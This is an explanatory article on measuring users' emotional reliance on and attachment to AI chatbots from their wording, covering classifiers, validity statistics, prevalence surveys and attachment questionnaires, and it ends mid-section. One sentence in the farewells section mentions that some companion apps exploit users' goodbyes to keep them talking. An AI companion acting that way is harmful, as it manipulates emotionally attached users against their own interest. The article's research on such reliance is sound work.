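# Measuring emotional reliance on AI from users' wording

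## What is emotional reliance on an AI, and why look for it in users' wording?

Emotional reliance on an AI means turning to a chatbot for comfort or for help managing one's feelings. People do this with general assistants such as ChatGPT and with companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer an artificial character to talk to over weeks or months. Most of these conversations are typed, so they leave a record. Researchers have begun to search that record for linguistic markers, which are features of a user's wording that they take as signs of a psychological state. Examples include a pet name for the assistant, an apology to it, or a remark that the user missed it. How reliable these markers are depends a good deal on which state the researcher wants to measure.

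Two invented messages show the difficulty. One user writes, "Hi! Could you shorten this cover letter to one page? Thank you so much, you're a lifesaver." Another writes, "I can't sleep unless I talk to you first."

The cover-letter message is friendlier, with a greeting, thanks and a compliment, but it shows little beyond good manners. Its writer would probably send the same words to a helpful colleague. The message about sleep has no greeting or affectionate words, yet it describes someone who needs the assistant to get through an ordinary part of the night. We still can't tell from it whether the writer is exaggerating, has slept badly for two nights or two years, has a partner in the next room, or is fond of the assistant rather than just using it as a sleep aid.

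### Five states that similar words can suggest

Affective use, the broadest of the five, is any use of a chatbot that involves emotional expression, support or companionship. Someone who writes to ChatGPT for comfort on the night their dog dies has made affective use of it, even if they never do so again.

Emotional reliance implies something more settled. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define it as the extent to which people look to an AI for support and for help managing their emotions, and they do not consider it a problem in itself. They reserve "emotional overreliance" for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. For example, a user might find it hard to stop, leave important judgments to the AI, or put it ahead of other people. They also distinguish overreliance from harm, since overreliance describes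 how a person uses the AI, regardless of the consequences.

It is hard to say where emotional overreliance begins. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the line is fairly clear in research on AI-assisted decisions, where overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. Comfort can't be wrong in that way, and to set a limit on quantity, someone would have to decide how many hours of consolation are too many. They therefore define overreliance by the kind of use rather than the amount. That seems right, but it makes overreliance harder to identify from text, because a sentence like "You're the only one I can talk to" may be a literal report of isolation or a figure of speech.

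Attachment is a felt bond with a particular figure, marked by seeking closeness and by distress at separation. The idea comes from the psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on children and their caregivers. Attachment anxiety is a personal trait, a lasting tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance with any partner, rather than a bond with a particular one. Users who have this trait had it before they first used the app.

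These states do not always occur together. A person can rely on whichever chatbot is open in the browser and not mind when it changes, which is reliance without attachment. Nguyen and colleagues note that someone may repeatedly use an AI to regulate emotions without thinking of it as a relationship. Another person can be very fond of a Replika character, miss it during an outage, and still sleep well and see friends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI may disempower users, scores attachment and dependency separately. Calling the AI "friend" or "buddy" counts towards attachment but not dependency. Gratitude and long use by themselves do not count as dependency, nor does extended emotional processing if the user keeps other support and functions normally.

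### Why wording attracts researchers, and why it misleads

Researchers usually measure psychological states with questionnaires. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), for example, uses the item "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI". Questionnaires reach only the people who agree to fill them in, but wording is available for every user, at no extra cost to the company that stores the chats. Chats also record what users wrote at the time, while survey answers rely on memory.

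Another advantage of studying users' wording is that it doesn't depend on how well they know themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared chatbot users' survey answers with chat histories that some of them donated. When asked for their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of respondents chose companionship. Among those who donated their histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship-oriented. Among donors who gave entertainment as their main reason, about 80% had conversations involving emotional support.

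Self-deception need not explain much of this striking gap. A survey question that allows only one answer hides people's second and third reasons. A single conversation in a user's whole history is a low threshold, and people who share their chats may differ from those who decline. Still, the comparison shows that a single survey answer can miss a great deal of what people do. Some users seem unsure about their own use. In a 2026 American survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, a fifth of those who used AI for social or personal purposes had asked an AI whether their use was healthy or dependent.

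However, one large risk is that users' wording may not reflect their reliance or attachment. Researchers can't observe either state directly and have to infer it from supposed traces. Nguyen and colleagues take this point from the measurement theorists Jacobs and Wallach, who warn of the gap between a theoretical construct and what a researcher counts in its place.

Inferring reliance from wording can produce both false positives and false negatives. Role-play is the clearest source of false positives, since a user who types "I can't live without you" may be voicing a character in a story. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of their initial 155 donated transcripts because they consisted solely of this kind of storytelling. Reliance may also not show in the wording at all. Someone who opens the app every night in distress may write three flat sentences about work. Compulsion and exclusivity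 are also patterns across weeks, so a single message carries only part of the evidence for them.

### Counting words and asking a model

The older way to analyze large amounts of text is to count words from fixed lists. The best-known program for this is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues developed. It compares each word of a text with lists for categories such as first-person pronouns, sadness or family, and calculates the percentage of words in each category.

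Of the two invented messages, the cover-letter request has 17 words, three of which are forms of "you" (18%), and the message about sleep has nine words, one of which is "you" (11%). A researcher who took second-person pronouns as a marker of attachment would therefore rank the job applicant as more attached. First-person pronouns reverse the order, with none in the request and two among the nine words about sleep (22%). But "I think I need new tyres", with two in six (33%), would score higher than either message. Word counting always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can inspect the word lists, but it cannot distinguish "I missed you" from "I missed a bracket in line 40" unless someone writes a rule for that phrase.

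The newer method uses a language model. A researcher defines the feature, usually with examples that do and don't qualify, and a program puts this definition into a prompt with a message or a whole conversation. The model returns a label, which may be a yes or no or a grade. Such a program is called a classifier, and its activation rate is the share of messages or conversations in which it finds the feature. If 30 of 1,000 conversations get a "yes" for "user expresses affection towards the assistant", the activation rate is 3%.

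A classifier can take context into account. A researcher can tell it that the user is writing a novel, and it can recognise the message about sleep as a statement of need even though none of its words are emotional. But the result depends on how the researcher phrased the definition and which model they used. A classifier that works well for one feature may also do badly on another. Nguyen and colleagues cite a test by Pangakis and colleagues of 27 classification tasks across 11 datasets, in which performance varied with both the task and the data. Pangakis and colleagues concluded that researchers should check a classifier's labels against human labels for each task.

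Agreement between the model and careful human readers can establish that a message is affectionate, but finding out whether its writer is attached to the AI requires evidence from outside the text.

### Checking a marker

That outside check is called criterion validity, which is how closely a measure agrees with an independent measure of the same thing. Suppose a researcher ranks ten users by how often they tell an assistant that they missed it, then ranks them by their distress when the service goes down for a day. If the two rankings nearly match, the marker has high criterion validity for distress at separation. If they look unrelated, the marker is measuring something else, possibly politeness.

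Researchers usually express the agreement as a correlation, a number that is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable in much of psychology, therefore leaves 91% of the variation between people unexplained.

The most convenient criterion for checking a measure based on wording is a questionnaire. But questionnaires depend on users' self-knowledge, which measuring from wording was supposed to avoid relying on. When the measure and the questionnaire disagree, either the measure or the user's answers may be wrong.

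Precision and recall also matter for yes-or-no decisions. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right. If a classifier flags 10 messages as expressing reliance and 7 of them do, its precision is 70%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. If the full set contains 20 messages that express reliance, finding 7 of them means a recall of 35%. A looser definition of reliance tends to raise recall and lower precision, because it catches more true cases but also more false ones.

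Precision depends as well on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people under examination. Imagine a classifier for overreliance that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users of a companion app where 200 are overreliant, it flags 160 of them and 40 others, so four flags in five are right. Among 1,000 users of a general assistant where only 10 are overreliant, it flags 8 of them and about 50 others. Now roughly six flags in seven are wrong, although nothing about the classifier has changed. In symbols, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

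precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, the false alarms swamp the true ones unless *f* is very small too.

### How many people turn to chatbots for emotional support

It is important to know how common these states are. The 2026 surveys vary widely in their results and mostly measure affective use, because respondents can often answer "yes" after a single occasion.

The most reliable US figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026 and designed to represent the whole adult population. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults use chatbots and that one in ten use them for emotional support or advice. Only 4% use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Use for emotional support or advice varies widely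 by age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Other surveys have found much higher rates. In November 2025, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues surveyed 4,641 members of an online panel in seven countries for *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), and found that 28.9% on average had used AI for emotional support. The American share was 31.5%, three times Pew's (*From Chatbots to Confidants* project website, 2026). The definition must be part of the reason, because respondents were told that emotional support included managing stress and personal reflection, which covers much that few people would call support. The American and British respondents were also younger and better educated than those elsewhere in the study.

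Estimates of emotional use of AI in Britain vary widely depending on the question asked. Amat-Lefort and colleagues put it at 59%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put it at one in three for emotional support, companionship and social interaction combined, with nearly 10% doing so weekly and 4% daily, as reported in eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025). Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly seek personal and emotional support from them at least occasionally, or about a fifth of their 2,002 respondents. Their question also covered help with important decisions. All three surveys took place or appeared within about two months of each other, so a real change in behaviour cannot explain the differences. The Institute's weekly and daily figures are probably the better guide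 to reliance, because reliance is a matter of habit.

Using AI for companionship is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Those users reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

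The Elon survey's questions come closest to covering attachment. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which shares its title with the 2025 study of donated chats, classifies 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". The label is broad, since using a chatbot for amusement qualifies. Only about a third of the group, or roughly 9% of online adults, had discussed their feelings with an AI, which is close to Pew's figure.

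In this group, 24% said they would miss the AI a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). These groups make up about 6% and 10% of all online adults, respectively.

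## How do questionnaires measure attachment to media figures and chatbots?

The Elon survey's question about missing an AI closely resembles an item in a 1985 questionnaire about television newsreaders: "I miss seeing my favorite newscaster when he or she is on vacation." By then researchers had been studying people's bonds with broadcasters for three decades. The chatbot scales of the 2020s draw on that work, on questionnaires about romantic partners, and on checklists for addiction. These origins affect what the items measure, so testing a linguistic marker against such a scale can only show whether the marker agrees with those items, whatever the scale is called.

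### Bonds with people on the screen

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in a 1956 article in the journal *Psychiatry*. They had noticed that radio and television hosts chatted to the audience as if to one person, and that people at home responded as if in conversation. This could lead to a one-sided relationship, since the performer controlled it and the viewer could only keep watching or stop. Horton and Wohl thought it mostly harmless. They called it "pathological" only when the bond replaced a person's own social life and defied reality. Nguyen and colleagues now draw a similar line between emotional reliance and overreliance.

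Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell turned the idea into the Parasocial Interaction Scale in 1985, for a study of loneliness and local television news. Viewers rated their agreement with 20 statements, such as "I think my favorite newscaster is like an old friend" and "I sometimes make remarks to my favorite newscaster during the newscast". Rubin and colleagues expected lonelier viewers to score higher but found no such link.

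Some of the 20 statements describe an experience that ends with the programme, such as feeling part of the newsroom team while watching. Others describe a relationship that continues between programmes, such as missing a newsreader who is on holiday. Jayson Dibble, Tilo Hartmann and Sarah Rosaen objected to this mixture in 2016. They used "parasocial interaction" only for the viewer's false sense, during viewing, that viewer and performer are aware of each other, and "parasocial relationship" for the longer bond. By that standard, the 1985 scale measured interaction poorly, despite its name. They preferred a scale that Hartmann and Goldhoorn had published in 2011, in which people who have just watched a clip rate whether the performer seemed to know they were there. For the lasting bond, Riva Tukachinsky had published a separate scale in 2010, which distinguishes parasocial friendship from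 parasocial love.

The same distinction applies to chat logs. A user who types "Thanks, that's kind of you" is responding to the current exchange, while "I missed you this week" refers to the time between exchanges. There is little reason to expect a count of thank-yous to correlate with scores on a scale of lasting attachment, even if it tracks how sociable the conversation felt.

### When the figure answers back

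Some of the older items do not work for chatbots because a chatbot replies. For example, one item asks whether viewers make remarks to the newsreader, which helps tell viewers apart because only some of them talk to their television. Every chatbot user talks to the chatbot, so all of them would answer "yes" to an equivalent item.

Researchers disagree about how far the theory holds for chatbots. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* points out that a chatbot responds in real time, adapts to the individual and can remember earlier exchanges, so a purely one-sided model misses much of the experience. A Harvard article on the work of marketing researcher Julian De Freitas similarly contrasts chatbots with celebrities, who offer only a one-way relationship. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), however, defines the bond as one-way and non-reciprocal.

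Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "one-sided", which can describe either the messages or the care in a relationship. Chatbots and users exchange messages, whereas television newsreaders could not reply to individual viewers. Whether a chatbot cares back is a separate question, and a user can feel cared for without believing that it does. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* reports interviews with 52 emotionally engaged users, of whom 21 spoke of the AI as having a consciousness of its own and 14 acknowledged that it was a program. A chatbot scale therefore needs items about being understood, refused or forgotten, which scales for newsreaders did not need.

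### EHARS: borrowing from romantic attachment

Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio instead based their 2025 Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) on a model of close relationships. They developed it at Waseda University, which describes the scale's two dimensions as attachment anxiety and avoidance toward AI. Typical items are "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me" for anxiety and "I prefer to keep distance from the AI" for avoidance.

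The same two dimensions appear in questionnaires about human partners, such as the ECR-SF, which researchers use to measure attachment anxiety as a lasting trait. EHARS measures only feelings about the AI. A person who constantly worries that friends will abandon them may not want emotional reassurance from ChatGPT, and would then score high on the trait but low on EHARS.

Questionnaires about partners also presuppose a partner and describe the style of the bond, so someone with low anxiety and low avoidance counts as securely attached. With a chatbot, the same scores could equally come from a user who has never thought about being close to it. EHARS is therefore better suited to measuring how people relate to an AI than whether they are attached to it at all.

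Asking AI for advice is not dependence, and EHARS does not treat it as dependence. But Neuroscience News reported, under the heading of widespread AI dependence, that nearly 75% of participants used AI for advice and that 39% viewed it as a stable presence.

Researchers usually report the reliability of such a scale as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. For *k* items whose average correlation with one another is *r*, it is approximately

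α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, a study from Beijing, gave EHARS to 474 people who used AI for more than practical tasks. The four anxiety items had an alpha of 0.885 and the three avoidance items 0.736, which imply average correlations between items of roughly 0.66 and 0.48. The anxiety items are nearly four versions of the same question, which makes their score consistent but narrow. Alpha also doesn't show whether the items measure attachment or something else they have in common.

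### LLM-D12: separating tasks from company

The Large Language Model Dependency Scale, or LLM-D12, addresses a different problem, which is that a general scale could give the same score to someone who uses AI heavily at work and a lonely person who uses it at night. Six items measure instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model for tasks and decisions, and six measure relational dependency, meaning reliance on it for company and emotional support. Respondents answer on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

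*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) lists all 12 items of the scale. The relational half includes "I share details about my private life with it" and "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". No item in that half is about missing the model or feeling bad without it. The two items closest to separation distress are instead in the instrumental half: "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" and "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy".

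The relational half of the scale measures emotional reliance and companionship more than attachment. One item, about feeling less need to talk to other people, touches on overreliance. Another is about the model making socialising more interesting, which most people would count as a benefit. The scale's developers, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), interpret scores in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* on the understanding that dependency need not mean dysfunction.

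Translated versions of the scale have performed well, at least on the usual statistical tests. Tran and colleagues report that an Arabic version also reproduced the scale's two halves.

| Version | Sample | Alpha, instrumental | Alpha, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | UK adults | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Turkish (Coşkun Aslan and colleagues) | 387 adults, mean age 25 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Spanish (Tran and colleagues) | 386 adults, mean age 28 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

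These figures describe regular users. The Spanish study included only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, and the Turkish study had a similar rule. Three of the scale's original developers (Raian Ali, Ala Yankouskaya and Sameha Alshakhsi) co-wrote both translation studies, so neither is an independent test.

The Turkish researchers had to drop one item, in which respondents say that they don't expect understanding from the model, don't discuss their feelings with it, and see it as only a tool. Someone who confides in the model but still sees it as a tool can't answer this accurately. It was also the only relational item in which agreement meant less dependency. Without such an item, the relational half can't distinguish people who agree with everything from people who are highly dependent.

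### HAABI: starting from what users say

The item about being "deeply emotionally dependent" comes from the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). Researchers at Beijing Normal University built the scale from interviews instead of an existing questionnaire. All 52 interviewees had formed some emotional connection with an AI; 45 were women, and 35 described the AI as a romantic partner. The researchers turned the interviewees' accounts into 51 statements, and three experts removed two of them.

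They then surveyed 673 Chinese users and used factor analysis, a technique that groups items people tend to answer alike, on the 474 who saw the AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative. Half of that group served to find the structure and the other half to test it. Twenty items survived, in four groups of five:

- emotional realism, the belief that the connection is genuine
- separation anxiety, distress at losing the AI or being cut off from it
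- emotional investment, which covers confiding in the AI and comforting it
- romantic intimacy

HAABI is the most useful of the three scales for testing markers such as "I missed you", because it has a separate score for separation anxiety. The full scale's alpha is 0.905, and the alphas of its four parts range from 0.76 to 0.82. By the formula above, 20 items with an alpha of 0.905 have an average correlation of only about 0.32, so HAABI's items are much more varied than the EHARS anxiety items, although its alpha is slightly higher.

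HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with EHARS anxiety, at 0.44 with the share of a user's conversations that were emotional, and at 0.27 with daily time spent. Time therefore accounts for only about 7% of the variation in bonding, which makes hours in the app a poor substitute for a questionnaire. The scores also correlated at 0.53 with a measure of flourishing that includes whether the AI gives the user's life meaning and purpose. Because a high HAABI score goes with feeling better about life with the AI as much as with feeling anxious about it, the score would be a poor warning sign by itself.

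People who called the AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5, those who called it a confidant or emotional outlet averaged 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. This is the strongest-looking result, but it is less impressive because respondents chose these labels themselves in the same survey, and people who had just described an AI as their romantic partner were unlikely to deny having feelings for it.

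Scores in the friend, partner or relative group also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.39. HAABI easily separates attached users from practical ones, but it is less able to rank attached users against each other. A study that recruits only devoted companion-app users could therefore find a weak correlation between wording and HAABI scores simply because the scores hardly differ.

### Scales taken from dependence and addiction

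The best-known trial of chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. It used existing questionnaires to measure two of its four outcomes, emotional dependence and problematic use. The questionnaire for emotional dependence was the ADS-9, a nine-item version of the Affective Dependence Scale, which Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues had published in Spain in 2022 to study dependence on other people. The one for problematic use was the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS).

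To use the ADS-9 with a chatbot, researchers have to replace the other person in its questions with the chatbot, which can change what an answer means. Fear of losing a partner is largely fear that the partner will choose to leave. As *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* observes, the threat to a bond with an AI comes from the platform, since an update or policy change can erase months of shared history. A user who worries about losing a chatbot may therefore be insecure, or may just know that such changes happen.

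The PCUS needed less alteration because its developers wrote it for ChatGPT, the product in the trial. Its 11 items follow the criteria for addiction in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Tran and colleagues summarise the items as covering preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, loss of control, conflict and the use of ChatGPT to change one's mood. Among other chatbot scales, one six-item measure adapts the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, and another draws on scales for smartphone and social media addiction.

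Some of these criteria transfer better than others. Continued use despite conflict with one's family is a bad sign with any technology, including ChatGPT. Tolerance, which means needing more of something for the same effect, is harder to interpret, since people also use a tool more as they discover what it can do. Tran and colleagues add that a single severity score can be the same for someone who uses a model heavily for efficiency and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The first user's messages may contain no emotional language, so a marker of affection based on wording could fail to predict PCUS scores even if it measures affection well.

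A questionnaire's name can mislead readers because different questionnaires may share it. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, lists two instruments called the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, from different research groups.

### Is it attachment or addiction at all?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues doubt that existing research has found either. Dolan (2026) describes their critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in the article *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. They examined 12 original studies from 2010 to 2025, separated physical robots from software, and compared what each study measured with strict psychological definitions.

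In classic attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment only if the person seeks closeness to the figure, feels distress at separation, turns to the figure when upset (a safe haven), and ventures into the world with the figure as a base (a secure base). Use counts as problematic only if the person loses control over it, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite real harm. Impram and colleagues accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots, but conclude that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, and that researchers often use both terms for something milder.

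This judgement is based on only 12 studies, which are not a complete set. The records of the original search had not survived, so the team had to reconstruct its selection. The period covered also ends before HAABI and the Turkish and Spanish versions of LLM-D12 appeared.

Two other reviews from 2026, however, reach compatible conclusions from different material. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) examined 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that definitions and measurements often failed to match. One study, for instance, set out to measure reliance but defined it as emotional bonding. Yan sorted the available instruments into those about addiction, attachment and delegating tasks, and found no good evidence that they measure one underlying condition. Yan worked alone and did not keep full search records either, but the point about the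 instruments can be checked against their items, and it holds for the scales described here.

The researchers who build these scales have a good response to doubts about whether they measure attachment. A 2025 scale by Hu and colleagues measures the four functions of attachment in users of social companion AI. In the HAABI team's interviews, 33 of 52 people described negative reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory, which resembles separation distress. The researchers can also dispute that the strict definition of attachment is the right test. The HAABI team set out to describe bonding with AI "on its own terms", without first deciding whether the bonds are real or healthy, and De Freitas argues that people already become attached to pets, celebrities and objects.

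Still, agreeing with a statement about a secure base is weaker evidence of having one than behavior would be. In her classic research on infants, Mary Ainsworth watched what children did when their mother left the room and came back, rather than relying on anyone's description of the bond. HAABI also has no factor that corresponds to a secure base. A secure base may be the hardest function for a chatbot to serve, because the bond has to make a person bolder elsewhere. On present evidence, some users show separation distress and use a chatbot as a safe haven, which can reasonably be called attachment in the everyday sense. It is still unclear whether they show the whole pattern of attachment.

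The reply is weaker for addiction, and the developers of LLM-D12 and HAABI mostly do not attempt one. The suggestive evidence comes from a survey of 123 Replika users, cited in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a relationship science review. Users who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. However, the survey recruited from social media groups for companion chatbots, where the most devoted users are likely to gather.

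### How good a yardstick is self-report?

Almost all of this research relies on self-reports. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, nearly all were surveys, and only one used an observer's ratings. More than half drew on college or university students. A common concern is that embarrassment may keep people from answering honestly. For example, a user who tells an AI "I love you" every night may not want to report it in a survey. The HAABI researchers raise this concern about their own items on romance and sex.

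Many users also have to guess how upset separation would make them, because they have never lost access to their AI for long. Research on emotional forecasting has repeatedly found that people overestimate how strongly and how long future events will affect them, and there is no obvious reason to expect chatbot users to predict more accurately.

Correlations between questionnaires can also be inflated. When the same person fills in HAABI and EHARS in one sitting, a general tendency to agree with statements raises both scores. Reverse-worded items would guard against this, but the HAABI team removed all of theirs because they formed a separate cluster. The same respondents also reported their time and emotional use from memory. The team recommends checking the scale against behaviour in future, including the emotional language people use.

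Finally, random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of marker × reliability of scale)

HAABI's separation-anxiety items have a reliability of about 0.80. Suppose a count of "I missed you" messages has a reliability of 0.50, because users type them irregularly, and the true correlation between saying they miss the AI and being anxious about losing it is 0.60. A study would then find a correlation of about 0.38. A researcher couldn't tell from that result alone whether the marker was weak or was good but measured over too few messages. Comparing each user's odd weeks with their even weeks would show how stable the marker is before it is compared with a questionnaire.

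## What do names, greetings, thanks, apologies and words of affection show?

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues showed that people are polite to computers without feeling anything for them. In one experiment, which Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in 1999, 30 people each did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance, either on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more favorably, and their ratings varied less. People similarly soften their feedback when the person they are judging asks for it. A second experiment with talking computers had the same result.

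The participants had only just started using the computer, so attachment can't explain their tact. Nass and Moon attribute it to habit. When a machine uses words and takes turns, people respond with the manners they have practised on each other all their lives. Researchers call this the "Computers Are Social Actors" view, and *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) credits it with establishing that users naturally apply social rules to machines. Even users with no bond to a chatbot will therefore probably show it some courtesy, so a polite word is a useful marker of attachment only if attached users write it more often than other users do.

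### Please and thank you

In an early study of chatbot logs, *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) analysed English conversations from a free website that offered mostly small language models between April and August 2023. Users wrote "please" and "you" much more often in their second message than in their first, and "thanks" became more frequent up to the fourth. Schneider and colleagues conjectured that people start out addressing a machine and then, after reading a fluent reply, begin to write as if to a person.

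Shorter messages and routine thanks could explain at least part of the rise. The researchers divided the number of polite words by the length of the message, and users' later messages tended to be shorter. One "please" scores 1% in a 100-word request but 10% in a ten-word follow-up. Thanks also came mostly in the last message, where they are an ordinary way to end a conversation. Schneider and colleagues doubted that researchers could reliably tell from logs alone how users think of the chatbot.

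People seem to overestimate how polite they are to AI. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of American AI users in one survey said they were always polite to it. But when Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to label the user's tone in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, it labelled 81.5% blunt, 11.6% neutral and 5.6% polite. The polite label was for users who write "please" or "thank you", hedge their requests or express appreciation.

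Different people produced the two figures, and one "please" in a long conversation might not earn the label "polite". The labels are also rough. Shao and colleagues checked each one by hand on only ten public conversations and rewrote the instructions until the model's answers matched theirs on all ten, which is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on new conversations. But only a very large error would bring 5.6% near 67%.

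A rare marker can still indicate attachment if the few people who use it are the attached ones, but the best experiment on politeness suggests that it isn't such a marker. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, had 1,684 people do a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Participants grew less polite as they went on, apart from a brief recovery at the start of a second task, and their politeness faded faster than it does between humans. If politeness came from a bond, it should have increased as people got to know the AI. However, the experiment covered only a session of tasks, and people who use a companion app for months may behave differently.

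Lazebnik and colleagues also randomly varied the AI's picture. Some participants saw a human face, some a robot icon and some no picture. Those who saw a human-like picture stayed polite for longer. Two users with the same feelings could therefore say "thank you" a different number of times because only one of their apps shows a human face.

The choice of polite words is also partly regional. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, examined 30 conversations in which British and American participants followed a recipe with help from what they took to be an automated assistant. Sixteen participants were "hyper-efficient" and mostly wrote messages like "next" to move to the next step. One participant was so much more polite than the rest that the researchers put this person in a separate group, yet this person thanked and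 praised the assistant without ever writing "please". The word is routine in British English, but Americans often avoid it, so counting it would partly measure users' nationality.

Affection is not prominent among the reasons people give for being polite to AI. Among Americans in TechRadar's survey who said they were always polite, 82% said it was because it is the nice thing to do, and the other 18% said it was in case of an AI uprising, presumably often as a joke. *To thank AI or not to thank* (2025), a blog post about discussions on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, found that 21% of respondents opposed thanking AI and 15% were undecided or said it depended. Many who did thank it called this almost a reflex or a matter of personal virtue.

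Others say "please" as a prompting technique, because they have read or believe that politeness improves a model's answers. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* describes a Japanese study in which moderately polite prompts could improve answers, while excessive flattery could make them worse. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared 22,500 pairs of prompts and answers across five models and three languages. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, but Spanish prompts worked best when they were assertive, and Hindi prompts when they were deferential and indirect.

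The experimental chat interface in *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* offers users a ready-made grateful reply that they can select. In logs from such a system, a thank-you may mean only that the user clicked the suggested reply.

### Apologies

An apology seems more telling than thanks because it implies that the AI could be hurt or inconvenienced, but it is also much rarer. Schneider and colleagues found that chatbots often apologised, typically while refusing a request, and that users seldom did. Counting "sorry" from both sides of the conversation would therefore mostly measure refusals. In the 2026 Claude.ai data, users were "deferential", meaning they apologised or hedged to excess, in only 0.4% of conversations, or about 1,000.

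The 30 cooking conversations contained one apology from a user, who wrote "what is the quantity of it sorry?" People often say sorry this way when clarifying a question or correcting themselves, as in "Sorry, I meant Tuesday", and it has little to do with remorse. "Sorry I haven't talked to you all week" is different, because it makes sense only if the assistant might have been waiting. Researchers should count the two kinds separately. It is plausible that users who apologise for an absence score higher on attachment scales, but no study appears to have tested this.

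### Greetings and farewells

A greeting can suggest that the user thinks of the AI as someone present, and a farewell can suggest that the user thinks of themselves as leaving someone behind. But both are also standard ways to open and close a conversation. In *Mind your manners*, politeness briefly returned at the start of the second task, which fits this conventional use, since people tend to be more formal at the start of an encounter.

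Speaking aloud also encourages social wording. Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 students used more politeness markers with ChatGPT by voice than in text. A user who switches from typing to talking may therefore seem to have grown closer to the assistant when only the medium has changed.

The best-known farewell comes from OpenAI's early testing of GPT-4o's voice mode, when a user told the model, "This is our last day together." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers thought such remarks expressed an emotional connection. They may well have been right, but the words alone aren't enough to show it, because a tester whose access was about to end could say the same thing drily.

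Still, saying goodbye for good is more revealing than "bye, talk tomorrow", because distress at separation is part of the definition of attachment. Everyday farewells matter mainly because some companion apps exploit them to keep people talking. No study seems to have tested greetings or farewells against an attachment questionnaire.

### "You" and "we"

The most evidence on "you" comes from *Bowling with ChatGPT* by Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026). They recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, who requested their chat histories under the EU data protection law's right of access and donated them. The dataset, InVivoGPT, covers December 2022 to January 2026 and contains 138,000 conversations and 825,000 turns (a user's message and ChatGPT's reply). Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the dataset leaves out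 casual users.

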